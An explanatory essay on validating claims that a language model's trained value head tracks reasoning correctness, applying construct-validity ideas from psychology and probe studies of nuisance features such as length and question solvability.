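# Validating claims that a trained value head tracks reasoning correctness

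## What is a value head, and what is it trained to estimate?

A value head is a small predictor attached to a language model. Partway through an answer, it uses the model's internal activity to estimate the probability that the answer will end up correct. Value heads came to language models from reinforcement learning, where they help determine which parts of an answer contributed to its success or failure. Researchers also use them to pick the best of several finished answers and to guide a search through possible next steps.

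A value head could predict success well without measuring whether the reasoning is correct, though researchers often read its output that way. It could rely on other cues, since easy questions mostly get right answers, long answers may more often be wrong, and a confident tone may go along with success. Psychologists have the same problem with test scores, which can predict school grades without measuring the ability the test is named for. They use the term "construct validation" for checking what a score measures. For value heads, this starts with the training objective, because "correct reasoning" can mean at least four different things and the head is trained to estimate only one of them.

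### From tokens to a single number

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the question and the answer so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the answer. In reinforcement learning terms, the question and partial answer together are the state, or prefix, and the next token is the action. The policy is the model in its role of producing answers, including sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one.

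Text generation can restart from any earlier point, which is impossible in most reinforcement learning environments. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) uses this by feeding a prefix back into the model and letting it finish the answer again, as often as the budget allows. Each such completion is called a rollout.

The model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers for that token, called the hidden state (2,560 numbers in a model such as Qwen3-4B). Normally, a language-modelling head converts the last layer's hidden state into token probabilities. A value head converts it into a single number instead. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, the value head is usually attached to a second model initialised from pretrained weights, and together they are called the critic. The critic is trained alongside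 the policy. In the simplest setting, the credit for a token is the final reward minus the critic's estimate just before that token. If the estimate was 0.3 and the answer was correct, earning a reward of 1, the token gets a credit of +0.7 and becomes more likely in future.

A probe is a simpler setup, in which the researcher freezes the language model, stores its hidden states and trains only a separate small network on them. Its results are interpreted differently because a critic may have learned whatever it relies on during its own training, whereas a probe can use only information that is in the frozen states or that it can compute from them.

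Later value heads follow two early systems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each of several thousand school math problems, labelled each solution by its final answer only, and trained a verifier on those labels to output a scalar after every token. Later work used the same design to guide step-by-step search. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a value head and its underlying model together to predict, from the question alone, the share of 30 sampled answers that would be right. They called this share P(IK), for "I know". Recent studies such as *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) estimate P(IK) by sampling and use it as a control to separate knowledge of the question from confidence in a particular answer.

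### Ranking and calibration

Two measures of accuracy recur in this literature, AUROC and calibration. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairings (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. A head is calibrated if, for every score it gives, the fraction of answers with that score that are correct equals the score. For example, 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 should be correct.

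A value head can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. If a policy gets 65% of its answers right, a head that always outputs 0.65 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Halving every score from a well-calibrated head doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the scores far too low. Something similar happened when Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia questions and tested it on arithmetic. The AUROC was high, at 0.928, but the Brier score, the mean squared gap between score and outcome, was 0.194. When they added arithmetic to the training set, the AUROC rose only to 0.987, while the Brier score fell to 0.042.

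### What training on outcomes aims at

Write s for a prefix and π for the policy. The continuation value is

V(s) = P(final answer correct | s, π),

the probability that the policy, continuing from s, reaches a correct final answer. Before any reasoning it is simply the solvability of the question for that policy. It belongs to prefix and policy jointly: change the temperature, or the cap on answer length, and V(s) may change although no word of the prefix has.

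*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly derives that sin²x = 0 in one case of a problem, then writes that the only solution is x = 0, overlooking the other multiples of π. V, estimated from rollouts started before and after that claim, falls by 0.992, which means that the share of continuations reaching the right answer drops from nearly all to almost none.

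Nobody can observe V(s) directly. Each finished answer has an outcome label Y, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the trainer copies that label onto every prefix of the answer. Even if the first half of a wrong answer is flawless, every prefix in it is therefore labeled 0. A head trained on these crude labels still learns something about V(s), for the following reason.

Take one particular hidden state h, and suppose that a fraction q of the training rows with that hidden state carry the label 1. If the head outputs g there, its average squared error on those rows is

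q(1 − g)² + (1 − q)g² = q(1 − q) + (g − q)².

The first term on the right does not depend on g, so the error is smallest at g = q. With seven successes in ten, an output of 0.7 gives an average squared error of 0.21, and an output of 0.9 gives 0.25. The other common loss, cross-entropy, is −q log g − (1 − q) log(1 − g). Its derivative is (g − q)/(g(1 − g)), which is also zero only at g = q. Both losses therefore train the head towards the average outcome given its hidden state, E[Y | h].

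Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave this argument for squared error, with the prefix itself in the place of h, and concluded that outcome supervision amounts to training a value model. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, proved the version for hidden states (their Proposition 1), and there a condition appears. The hidden state is a function of the prefix, so averaging outcomes given h comes to the same as averaging V(s) over all the prefixes that produce that h:

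E[Y | h] = E[V(s) | h].

This equals V(s) only if the hidden state keeps all the information in the prefix that is relevant to the expected outcome, a condition Subhnil and colleagues call representation sufficiency. If two equally common prefixes with values 0.9 and 0.3 lead to the same hidden state, the best possible output is 0.6 for both. A head that outputs 0.6 is wrong about each prefix but still perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the answers it scores at 0.6 succeed. Good calibration is therefore not evidence of sufficiency. Subhnil and colleagues do not test for sufficiency, and they warn that reading two fixed layers at one token can discard relevant information.

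The theorem describes an optimum with unlimited data. In a real training set, a long prefix appears only once, with one label, so there is no average to take for that prefix. The head instead averages across similar hidden states, and its architecture and training data determine which states count as similar. The proof doesn't guarantee that those states share sound reasoning rather than, say, an easy question.

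How the loss weights each step also affects what the head learns to estimate. Subhnil and colleagues count every step once, so a long answer contributes more rows than a short one. If one correct answer has 10 steps and one wrong answer has 30, a head with no information would settle at 10/40, or 0.25, although half the answers are right. This distortion disappears if the hidden state is sufficient. The loss that Kazemnejad and colleagues write down averages within each answer first, which removes that imbalance but introduces another. Suppose half the continuations from a prefix succeed, giving answers with a total length of 10 tokens, and half fail, giving answers with a total length of 30. Each row from a success then has three times the weight of a row from a failure, so the optimum is 0.75 where V(s) is 0.5, even for a head with full information.

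Temporal-difference learning is an alternative to training every estimate on the outcome label. It trains the estimate at each prefix towards the estimate one token later, and only the last estimate towards the actual result. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026), whose main claim concerns "value neurons", trains its probe this way. With estimates v and a discount factor γ (1 means no discounting), the error at step t is γv(s_t) − v(s_{t−1}), the error at the end is the reward minus v(s_T), and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. The paper's stated reason for using this method is that direct regression on the final reward "can rely on static question-level correlates".

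The loss alone does not prevent a head from repeating the question's solvability p at every prefix. With γ = 1, all of that head's errors are zero except the last, whose square averages p(1 − p). The true value function has the same expected total loss, because its successive changes are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the outcome. The training procedure does favour the true value function: if the trainer holds each later estimate fixed as a target, and the hidden state is sufficient, V(s) is the fixed point of training. Whether a probe trained this way relies less on the question has to be tested experimentally.

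Rollouts give a more direct target but take more compute. The rollout rate, which is the share of K completions sampled from a prefix that succeed, has expected value V(s) and variance V(s)(1 − V(s))/K. At V(s) = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.18 with eight rollouts and 0.03 with the 256 that Kazemnejad and colleagues treat as ground truth. An ordinary outcome label is the case K = 1, which is much noisier but needs no further sampling once the answer exists.

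Small samples are most misleading when the true success rate is low. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026), 28 of 76 prefixes with no success in the first eight samples had at least one by the sixty-fourth. The labelling method can also change what the value head is trained to estimate. Subhnil and colleagues include in every batch one completion that always takes the most likely token, so their success rate estimates a mixture of two policies. Hard labels, which mark a prefix 1 if any of K rollouts succeeds, train the head to estimate 1 − (1 − V(s))^K. With V(s) = 0.1 and eight rollouts, this is 0.57.

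### Four meanings of correct reasoning

"Correct reasoning" can mean four things. It can mean that the final answer is correct, which is a fact about one finished answer. It can mean that the continuation value is high, which depends on a prefix and a policy. It can mean that the steps are valid, which depends on the text alone. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it. Finally, it can mean that the model is confident, as measured by a percentage it states, how consistently it gives the same answer, or P(True), the probability it assigns to "True" when prompted about its own answer. The four are easy to confuse because they often agree. The term "process reward model" is also ambiguous. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out, it refers both to models that judge individual steps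 and to models that predict eventual success.

Solutions with correct answers contain bad steps often enough to matter. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step. This count overstates how often an invalid argument led to the right answer, because the label marks the first false claim whether or not the answer depends on it. The two independent reviews also agreed on whether there was an error in only 79.3% of the solutions they both covered. In *GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning over a supplied text, 49.5% of the responses with at least one unfaithful step still reached a correct answer. Some of those steps used a remembered fact instead of the text, which is a fault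 of faithfulness more than of logic. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to judge solutions to competition mathematics problems and found an average of 0.17 fatal defects in those with correct answers and 2.31 in those with wrong answers.

A continuation value is the probability of reaching a correct final answer from a given prefix, while a final answer is the result of just one continuation. From a prefix with V(s) = 0.9, one continuation in ten still fails on average. Subhnil and colleagues call a wrong answer a near miss if a correct answer was still recoverable at every prefix they checked. The reverse case is a correct answer reached by luck from a low-value prefix. A high value also need not reflect correct reasoning. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 would be right about three times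 in four if it picked integers at random.

The most important distinction for value heads is between continuation value and step validity. A prefix can have a low value without any invalid steps, or a high value despite one. The simplest example is a question with no reasoning after it, which contains no invalid step but has a value near zero if it is too hard for the policy. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes resampling failed answers from the last valid segment before the reasoning went wrong. Some then reached the right answer, while others failed in every continuation tried, although with a finite number of tries, V(s) may have been small rather than zero. Conversely, a policy that checks its work can write a false step, notice it and recover, so the prefix ending in the false step keeps a high value.

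Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, found that rollout labels from seven models matched human judgements of the steps between 61% and 67% of the time. These were hard labels, which pass a step if a single rollout from it succeeds, so some of the disagreement comes from that rule rather than from continuation value itself. Xie and colleagues hold that the correctness of a step should not depend on who continues from it, and they treat the mismatch as label noise. Yu and colleagues take the opposite view for search, where the aim is to estimate the prospect of success and the validity of past steps is a poor substitute. Both positions are reasonable for their purposes, but a single score cannot be meant to measure both step correctness and the prospect of success.

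Confidence can also differ from the other three. Kadavath and colleagues found that without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 50%, so it was little help in judging whether the answer was right. Confidence measured by consistency can also differ from continuation value, since a model that gives the same wrong answer on every attempt is perfectly consistent but has a rollout success rate of zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a tendency of this kind. Adding an irrelevant passage to graduate economics questions cut the probability of a correct answer from 0.622 to 0.491, yet on some types of task the models repeated their answers more consistently.

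*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) compared four models' stated confidence at each step with where their derivations went wrong. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being valid given the ones before, the chance that all ten are valid is about 60%. But the models' stated confidence in the whole derivation hardly differed from their confidence in the latest step. Their uncertainty about single steps identified those from the first error onwards with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58, close to chance. The labels explain part of this weak result, since a step after the error can be a valid deduction from a wrong number. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* avoids this problem by labelling prefixes instead of steps, so that once a prefix contains an error, every longer one also counts as erroneous.

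Of these four, outcome training targets the continuation value, averaged over prefixes that the hidden state does not distinguish. Training on rollout success rates has the same target, as does undiscounted temporal-difference learning. Once a solution is complete, the target is the correctness of its final answer. The loss includes neither the validity of steps nor the model's confidence, though each can influence the score to the extent that it helps predict success. Cobbe and colleagues show a solution with a correct answer but a muddled explanation, to which their verifier gave a low score. They judged the low score correct, but the training loss would have penalized it because the label depends only on the final answer.

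## Why does accurate prediction not settle what the head measures?

A value head with a high AUROC ranks most correct answers above most incorrect ones, but the AUROC does not show which properties of the answers the score depends on. More test data of the same kind would not show this either. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why with two imaginary scores.

Let T be the attribute a researcher wants to measure, with T = 1 if it is present and T = 0 if it is absent. Let N be a nuisance attribute, which is distinct from T but may be correlated with it. One score is T, and another is T + aN, where a is a constant between 0 and 1. T + aN is at least 1 when T = 1 and at most a when T = 0, so both scores rank every positive case above every negative one and have an AUROC of 1. But if N changes while T stays the same, only T + aN changes.

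Suppose a value head adds 1 to an answer's score if the answer is correct and 0.4 if it is short. Correct answers then score 1.4 if short and 1 if long, while wrong answers score 0.4 or 0, so the head ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. But trimming a long wrong answer until it counts as short raises its score from 0 to 0.4, even though it is still wrong.

When the target and the nuisance are correlated, the nuisance can outweigh the target while barely reducing accuracy. Suppose that 90% of correct answers are short, 90% of wrong answers are long, and a = 1.5. A short wrong answer then scores 1.5, while a long correct answer scores only 1. But only 10% of correct answers are long and only 10% of wrong answers are short, so these pairs make up 1% of all comparisons between a correct and a wrong answer, and the AUROC is still 0.99. A head that responded only to length would reach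 0.90.

### Construct validity

In the 1950s psychologists worked out what kinds of evidence could tell such scores apart, because they needed to measure attributes such as anxiety, which no single observation defines. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) contrasts measuring such attributes with ordinary prediction. An employer may ask applicants to manipulate blocks only because the score predicts how well they will do the job. The employer can judge the test by how well its scores correlate with job performance, which is the criterion. Construct validity becomes an issue when someone says that a score measures an attribute, or construct, that no available criterion fully captures.

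In Cronbach and Meehl's main example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If the goal is only to predict sweating, that coefficient is enough. But if the test's author says it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students might also sweat at the news. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine further studies in which the test correlates at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, and at 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims. The positive correlations fit anxiety, and the near-zero ones make ambition an unlikely explanation.

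These results count as evidence only because a theory of anxiety predicts them. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, a set of laws that connect constructs to each other and to observable things. For a value head that supposedly measures whether reasoning is correct, the network might predict that the score falls at the first step that doesn't follow, and recovers if the policy finds and repairs the mistake. It might also predict that adding harmless words to an answer doesn't change the score. Without predictions like these, which could turn out false, the researcher's claim can't be tested.

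People also have to agree on the network before they can agree on the evidence. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault while another includes repressed hostility, so the same result can convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not. People can also mean different things by "correct reasoning". Solvability, for example, is a nuisance for a claim about step validity but part of the construct for a claim about continuation value. Length can also be a legitimate influence on continuation value, if a long prefix leaves the policy too few tokens to finish.

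A failed prediction does not by itself show what went wrong. If a head's score stays flat where a labeller has marked an error, the head may be insensitive to errors. The theory may also be wrong, because this policy usually repairs such errors and the continuation value never fell. Or the labeller may have marked a harmless step. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to revise the theory after a failed prediction, but only if they test the revised version on new data.

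The standard used to judge a test may also be less accurate than the test. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, and later trusted thermometers over touch because their readings were more regular and fitted physical theory better. A value head could likewise, in principle, be more accurate than the human or machine labels of reasoning steps. But its disagreements with those labels are not evidence that it is. People came to trust thermometers because of many other successful predictions.

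Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, divided the evidence into two kinds. Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct, for instance between a head's score and the share of rollouts that succeed from the same prefix. Discriminant evidence shows that a score does not follow other constructs it is supposed to differ from. A test can fail by correlating too highly with something else. Since constructs are often correlated in reality, a correlation between the score and length need not be a fault: if wrong answers tend to be long, even a perfect measure of correctness will correlate with length. What matters is whether the score still depends on length among answers that are equally correct. (Their matrix also separates agreement due to the construct from agreement due to a shared method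 of measurement.)

Correlations sometimes set an upper limit on how much of the variation in a score can reflect its construct. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. At least 16% (0.40²) of the reliable variation in the creativity scores therefore has nothing to do with creativity. The same calculation works for the correlation between a value head's scores and length only after the researcher has held correctness fixed, because correctness and length are not independent in ordinary data.

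Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with nomological networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### An argued interpretation, or a cause

Later theorists disagreed about what validity belongs to. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, whose position came to dominate educational testing, held that it belongs to an interpretation or use of test scores, not to the test itself, and depends on how well evidence supports that interpretation or use. Messick distinguished two main faults. A test may leave out part of the construct, as a value head would if it responded to arithmetic slips but not to bad logic. Its scores may also vary with something irrelevant, such as response length.

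Kane asked people who use test scores to write out the argument from a score to a conclusion and to support every inference in it. Suppose an engineer stops an answer because the head gave it 0.2 after 500 tokens. The engineer is using that one reading to infer the score the head would typically give to similar prefixes, then the chance of success on users' questions, and finally that stopping is worthwhile. An AUROC on held-out competition problems supports only part of this argument. The engineer would need separate evidence to also tell users that the answer was stopped because its logic was faulty.

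Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On their account, validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

Whether a value head has a real attribute to measure depends on what it is claimed to track. Step validity exists, because whether a step follows from earlier ones is a fact about the text. A single quantity of "reasoning quality", running from 0 to 1, may not exist, and the term could be a loose name for a mixture of progress, difficulty and the absence of errors.

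The causal condition also implies that a head measures something already present in the prefix or in the model's hidden state, because the final answer comes after the head's score and cannot cause it. Similarly, a barometer predicts tomorrow's storm by measuring today's air pressure, which causes the reading and also helps bring the storm. The researcher still has to find out what the head measures.

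However, the two-score argument is awkward for the causal view. In T + aN, changes in either T or N cause changes in the score, so the score counts as valid for both. Borsboom and colleagues could answer that this concerns how well the score measures T, not whether it measures T at all. That answer is consistent, but anyone who reads a change in the score as a change in correctness still needs discriminant evidence. The argued-interpretation view is the more practical starting point for value heads because a single head often serves several purposes. The causal view adds a useful requirement, which is to change the attribute itself and see whether the score responds.

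### From people to language models

Psychologists developed these methods for people. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) applies them to measures of social bias in language models, and warns that anyone who does so has to decide what replaces the human test-taker. If each test-taker is a whole model, samples will be tiny, because testing hundreds of models is far harder than testing hundreds of people. If each is a prefix, a researcher can sample as many as the budget allows, and can even change one sentence of a prefix and run the same model on it again, which has no equivalent with people. However, prefixes sampled from one policy are evidence only about that policy, no matter how many there are.

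Researchers in language processing have adopted some measures before establishing what they measured. One example is the Word Embedding Association Test, which is meant to detect bias by comparing how close words lie to lists of pleasant and unpleasant words in a model's internal representation. van der Wal and colleagues report that its results depend heavily on word frequency and on which words are in the lists. The results also don't seem to predict bias in the tasks people use those representations for.

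Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar problem with general abilities. Researchers had borrowed factor analysis from psychology, where it explains many test scores by a few underlying abilities, and applied it to the benchmark results of many language models. Larger models do better on almost everything, so the "ability" they found largely reflected the number of parameters. When Kearns explicitly included model size in the analysis, the dominant factor disappeared and the estimates predicted performance on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately. In evaluations of value heads, question difficulty could similarly be one strong influence that makes many different scores agree.

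### Measuring dependence on a nuisance

Researchers who train probes have long worried that a powerful probe might learn the task from its own training data instead of finding the answer in the hidden states, which would also make its accuracy misleading. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does well on random labels is good at memorising, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the hidden states. Because control tasks test the probe's capacity, a simple linear probe that read off nothing but length could pass easily and still not measure correctness.

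Klein addresses the correlated nuisance N with four measures, including decodability, leakage and conflict. Decodability, the usual measure, is the AUROC of the score for the target T on test data where T and N are as strongly correlated as in training. Leakage is how well the score separates cases by N when T is fixed. It is calculated as the distance between 0.5 and the AUROC for N, averaged over T = 0 and T = 1, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. Conflict is the AUROC for T on only the cases where T and N disagree.

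Measuring edit sensitivity requires editing the text. A nuisance-only edit changes N and is meant to leave T unchanged. Klein averages the change in the score under such edits, counting a shift towards the value of N that accompanied T = 1 in training as positive. Klein then divides this by the average score gap between T = 1 and T = 0 in data where T and N are uncorrelated. The result is 0 if the edits cause no net shift and 1 if they move the score as far as a change in T would.

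The imaginary scores from above show how the measures differ, with T and N agreeing in 90% of cases:

| Measure | T | T + 0.4N | T + 1.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Leakage | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conflict | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Edit sensitivity | 0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Decodability hardly distinguishes them. Conflict reveals the nuisance N only when N outweighs the target T. It can also give a useless score a good result because, as Klein points out, −N ranks T perfectly on cases where T and N disagree. Leakage detects any dependence on N, but in this noiseless example it would be 0.5 even for T + 0.01N, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Edit sensitivity recovers the constant a itself, but it is the hardest to obtain because someone has to write the edits and check that they changed nothing else.

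### Equally accurate probes that differ

Klein measured this on short texts in four settings. In restaurant reviews from CEBaB, the target was the reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. In biographies, the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was gender. The other two settings used Amazon reviews, and the target was negative sentiment. The nuisance was the presence of a negation such as "not" in one, and a first-person reference such as "I" or "my" in the other.

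The linear probes took as input the averaged hidden states of two frozen models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, at seven depths. Three common training methods with various settings gave 70 standard probes for each combination of model and data. Another 35 used a correction that estimates the nuisance's directions in the hidden states and removes them before training. Klein resampled the training texts so that target and nuisance agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of them.

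CEBaB already contained edits by human writers. A language model wrote the edits for the other collections, for example changing "doesn't work" to "fails" or "Would recommend" to "I would recommend". Two judge models compared the texts in each pair, with no indication of which was the edit or what it was supposed to change. Klein kept an edit only if both judges rated the target unchanged, the new text at least as fluent and the rest of the meaning largely intact. Both also had to confirm that the nuisance had changed, except in the Amazon reviews, where a word list was used to check this. The share of edits kept ranged from 41% in CEBaB to 93% in the biographies. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, showed how much scores move when neither the target nor the nuisance changes.

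The next table gives edit sensitivities for Qwen2.5-7B after training on data with 90% agreement. The range covers standard probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01. The other columns show the probe that each of three selection rules picked on separate development data.

| Setting | Range among equivalent probes | Highest AUROC | Highest conflict score | Highest conflict score, corrected probes included |
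|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation / gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Sentiment / negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment / first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

In the biographies, 65 of the 70 standard probes were equivalent in accuracy, with the best at 0.998, yet some were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others. In the restaurant reviews, rewriting a customer's opinion of the food could move the "service" score most of the way to the opposite verdict. Placebo edits moved scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06, but in CEBaB they were smaller than the human rewrites, so the comparison tends to overstate the rewrites' effect.

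Higher accuracy did not reliably go with lower sensitivity either, and the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Convergent evidence was no better at identifying the good probes. In CEBaB, every probe close to the best responded strongly to edits that changed the opinion of the service, but their sensitivity to the opinion of the food ranged from about zero to 0.89.

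The Amazon reviews offer the most telling comparison because the nuisances relate differently to sentiment in ordinary writing. Negations occur in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person references are about equally common in both. If probes picked up a nuisance because of its natural link with the target, they should have relied more on negation. But after training on the same artificial correlation, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. When Klein trained on data without the correlation, the net shift nearly vanished in the biographies and the Amazon reviews, so the training data had produced most of the reliance.

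A simple probe shows how this happens. In a simulation, Klein represents each text as a vector Tu + Nv plus noise, where u and v are unit vectors. Suppose T and N agree with probability ρ in training, and the probe scores texts along the difference between the average vectors of the two target classes. That difference is u + (2ρ − 1)v, because N = 1 with probability ρ when T = 1 and 1 − ρ when T = 0. If u and v are at right angles, switching T from 0 to 1 raises the score by 1, and switching N raises it by 2ρ − 1. With ρ = 0.9, the edit sensitivity is therefore 0.8. Klein's simulated probes, which included other training methods, had an edit sensitivity of about 0.75.

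With ρ = 0.5, the nuisance term drops out and the probe scores along u alone. But if u and v point partly in the same direction, adding v still raises the score by the cosine of the angle between them. Balanced training data would not remove this dependence. In CEBaB, the cosine between the service and food directions ranged from 0.65 to 0.83, and Klein found that this overlap roughly predicted the food sensitivity of probes built from class averages. Probes trained by logistic regression showed much less of this sensitivity.

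Selecting probes by conflict score instead of overall accuracy lowered edit sensitivity in all three settings where the usual choice was sensitive, and AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on average. When the candidates included the corrected probes, sensitivity fell in every setting and AUROC fell by no more than 0.007. Selecting by conflict score requires labels for the nuisance but no edits. Selecting for low leakage was less reliable and slightly increased sensitivity to negation.

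An additional experiment on toxic comments resembles the T + 1.5N case. The best toxicity probe for Qwen reached an AUROC of 0.932 when toxicity was correlated with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people. But the most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments that mentioned these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. The judges rejected most of the experiment's edits, because swapping the group in a sentence often changes what the sentence asserts, so Klein kept the experiment out of the main results.

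Edit quality is the weakest part of the evidence in the main settings too. The two judges agreed only poorly to moderately. In CEBaB, where human labels were available, 94% of the accepted pairs were correct, compared with 83% of all pairs judged. Two other language models rated between 12% and 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits as wrong, for instance because the opinion had become weaker. The ranking of probes changed little under looser or stricter filters, so bad edits probably do not explain the differences between probes, but they could well affect the exact size of the sensitivities.

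Klein did not study reasoning correctness. A reader can see service, occupation and sentiment in a short text, whereas finding a false step may require redoing a derivation. These numbers don't measure how strongly any value head depends on length or difficulty, but that dependence would arise in the same way. If difficulty, length or tone is correlated with success in a value head's training data, the head will tend to learn that correlation unless the trainer balances the data, and the outcome loss does not penalise it for doing so.

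### If correctness has a ground truth

Construct validity is a problem for value heads as well as for psychological tests, even though mathematics has an answer key and anxiety has no definitive criterion. A head that accurately predicts which answers are right may not be measuring whether the reasoning is correct.

Accurate prediction is enough for many uses. Someone choosing the best of ten sampled answers only needs the head to pick correct answers more often than the alternatives do, on the kind of questions it will be used on. It doesn't matter whether the head does this by relying on length, and removing the influence of length could even make it worse. Psychologists who design questionnaires face a similar choice, because the items that best forecast a diagnosis are often not the ones that best measure a single trait.

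The answer key covers only the final answer. The validity of each step is judged by a person or a model, and reviewers disagree about errors often enough that these judgements need validating too. Even a perfect key would not settle what the head measures, because in the two-score argument T is known exactly for every case and the scores T and T + aN still have the same AUROC.

Testing the head on many kinds of data helps when the nuisance is strong. The AUROC of T + 1.5N falls from 0.99 to 0.75 if length and correctness become unrelated, and to 0.19 if 90% of correct answers are long and 90% of wrong ones are short. But choosing test data to break or reverse a particular correlation is already discriminant validation. Klein's conflict measure is an AUROC on data of this kind.

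A head that outputs T + 0.4N has an AUROC of 1 however T and N are correlated, so AUROC would not expose the nuisance N on any test data. N does no harm when the head only ranks finished answers, but it misleads anyone who interprets a change in the score as a change in the reasoning. If N stands for a confident tone, a sentence that only makes the answer sound surer raises the score by 0.4. A researcher who plots the score along the answer would see progress in the reasoning where there was none, and a training method that gives each step credit for the rise in the estimate would reward the sentence.

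Claims about what a model represents depend even more on this distinction. When a probe predicts correctness from hidden states, researchers may conclude that the model has information about whether its reasoning is sound. If the probe's accuracy comes from length, the result shows only that the hidden states contain information about length. Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the interpretation. Klein recommends that anyone who says a direction in the hidden states measures a concept should name the plausible nuisances and report discriminant evidence for each. Passing these checks is necessary but does not establish validity, because a nuisance that nobody thought of could still explain the probe's accuracy. Finding out whether the model uses the information requires a separate test that changes the hidden states instead of the text.

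Nuisance-only edits can lengthen an answer or make it sound less certain while keeping its argument. They work less well for solvability, because making a question easier turns it into a different question, often with a different answer. To hold solvability fixed, researchers have to compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question.

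## Is the head only reading how solvable the question is?

Suppose a policy solves half the questions in a test set 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and a value head gives a score of 1 to every answer to an easy question and 0 to every answer to a hard one. About 90% of the correct answers are to easy questions, and 90% of the incorrect ones are to hard questions. A randomly chosen correct answer therefore outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two tie with probability 0.18, and a tie counts as half a win, so the AUROC over all answers is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. But two answers to the same question always tie, so the AUROC within questions is 0.50.

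Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give nearly the same example. They study token certainty, which is how strongly a model favours its most likely next tokens, and which many methods treat as a sign of correctness. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relation between the two kinds of AUROC as

pooled AUROC = λ × (within-question AUROC) + (1 − λ) × (between-question AUROC),

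where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both answers are to the same question. In most test sets λ is tiny. Zhou and colleagues sampled many answers to each question from five models, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and λ still averaged only 0.95%. One of their certainty measures ranked the correct answer higher in 58.3% of same-question pairs and 80.1% of different-question pairs, which gave a pooled AUROC of 0.799. If the measure had ranked every same-question pair correctly, the pooled figure would have risen only to about 0.803.

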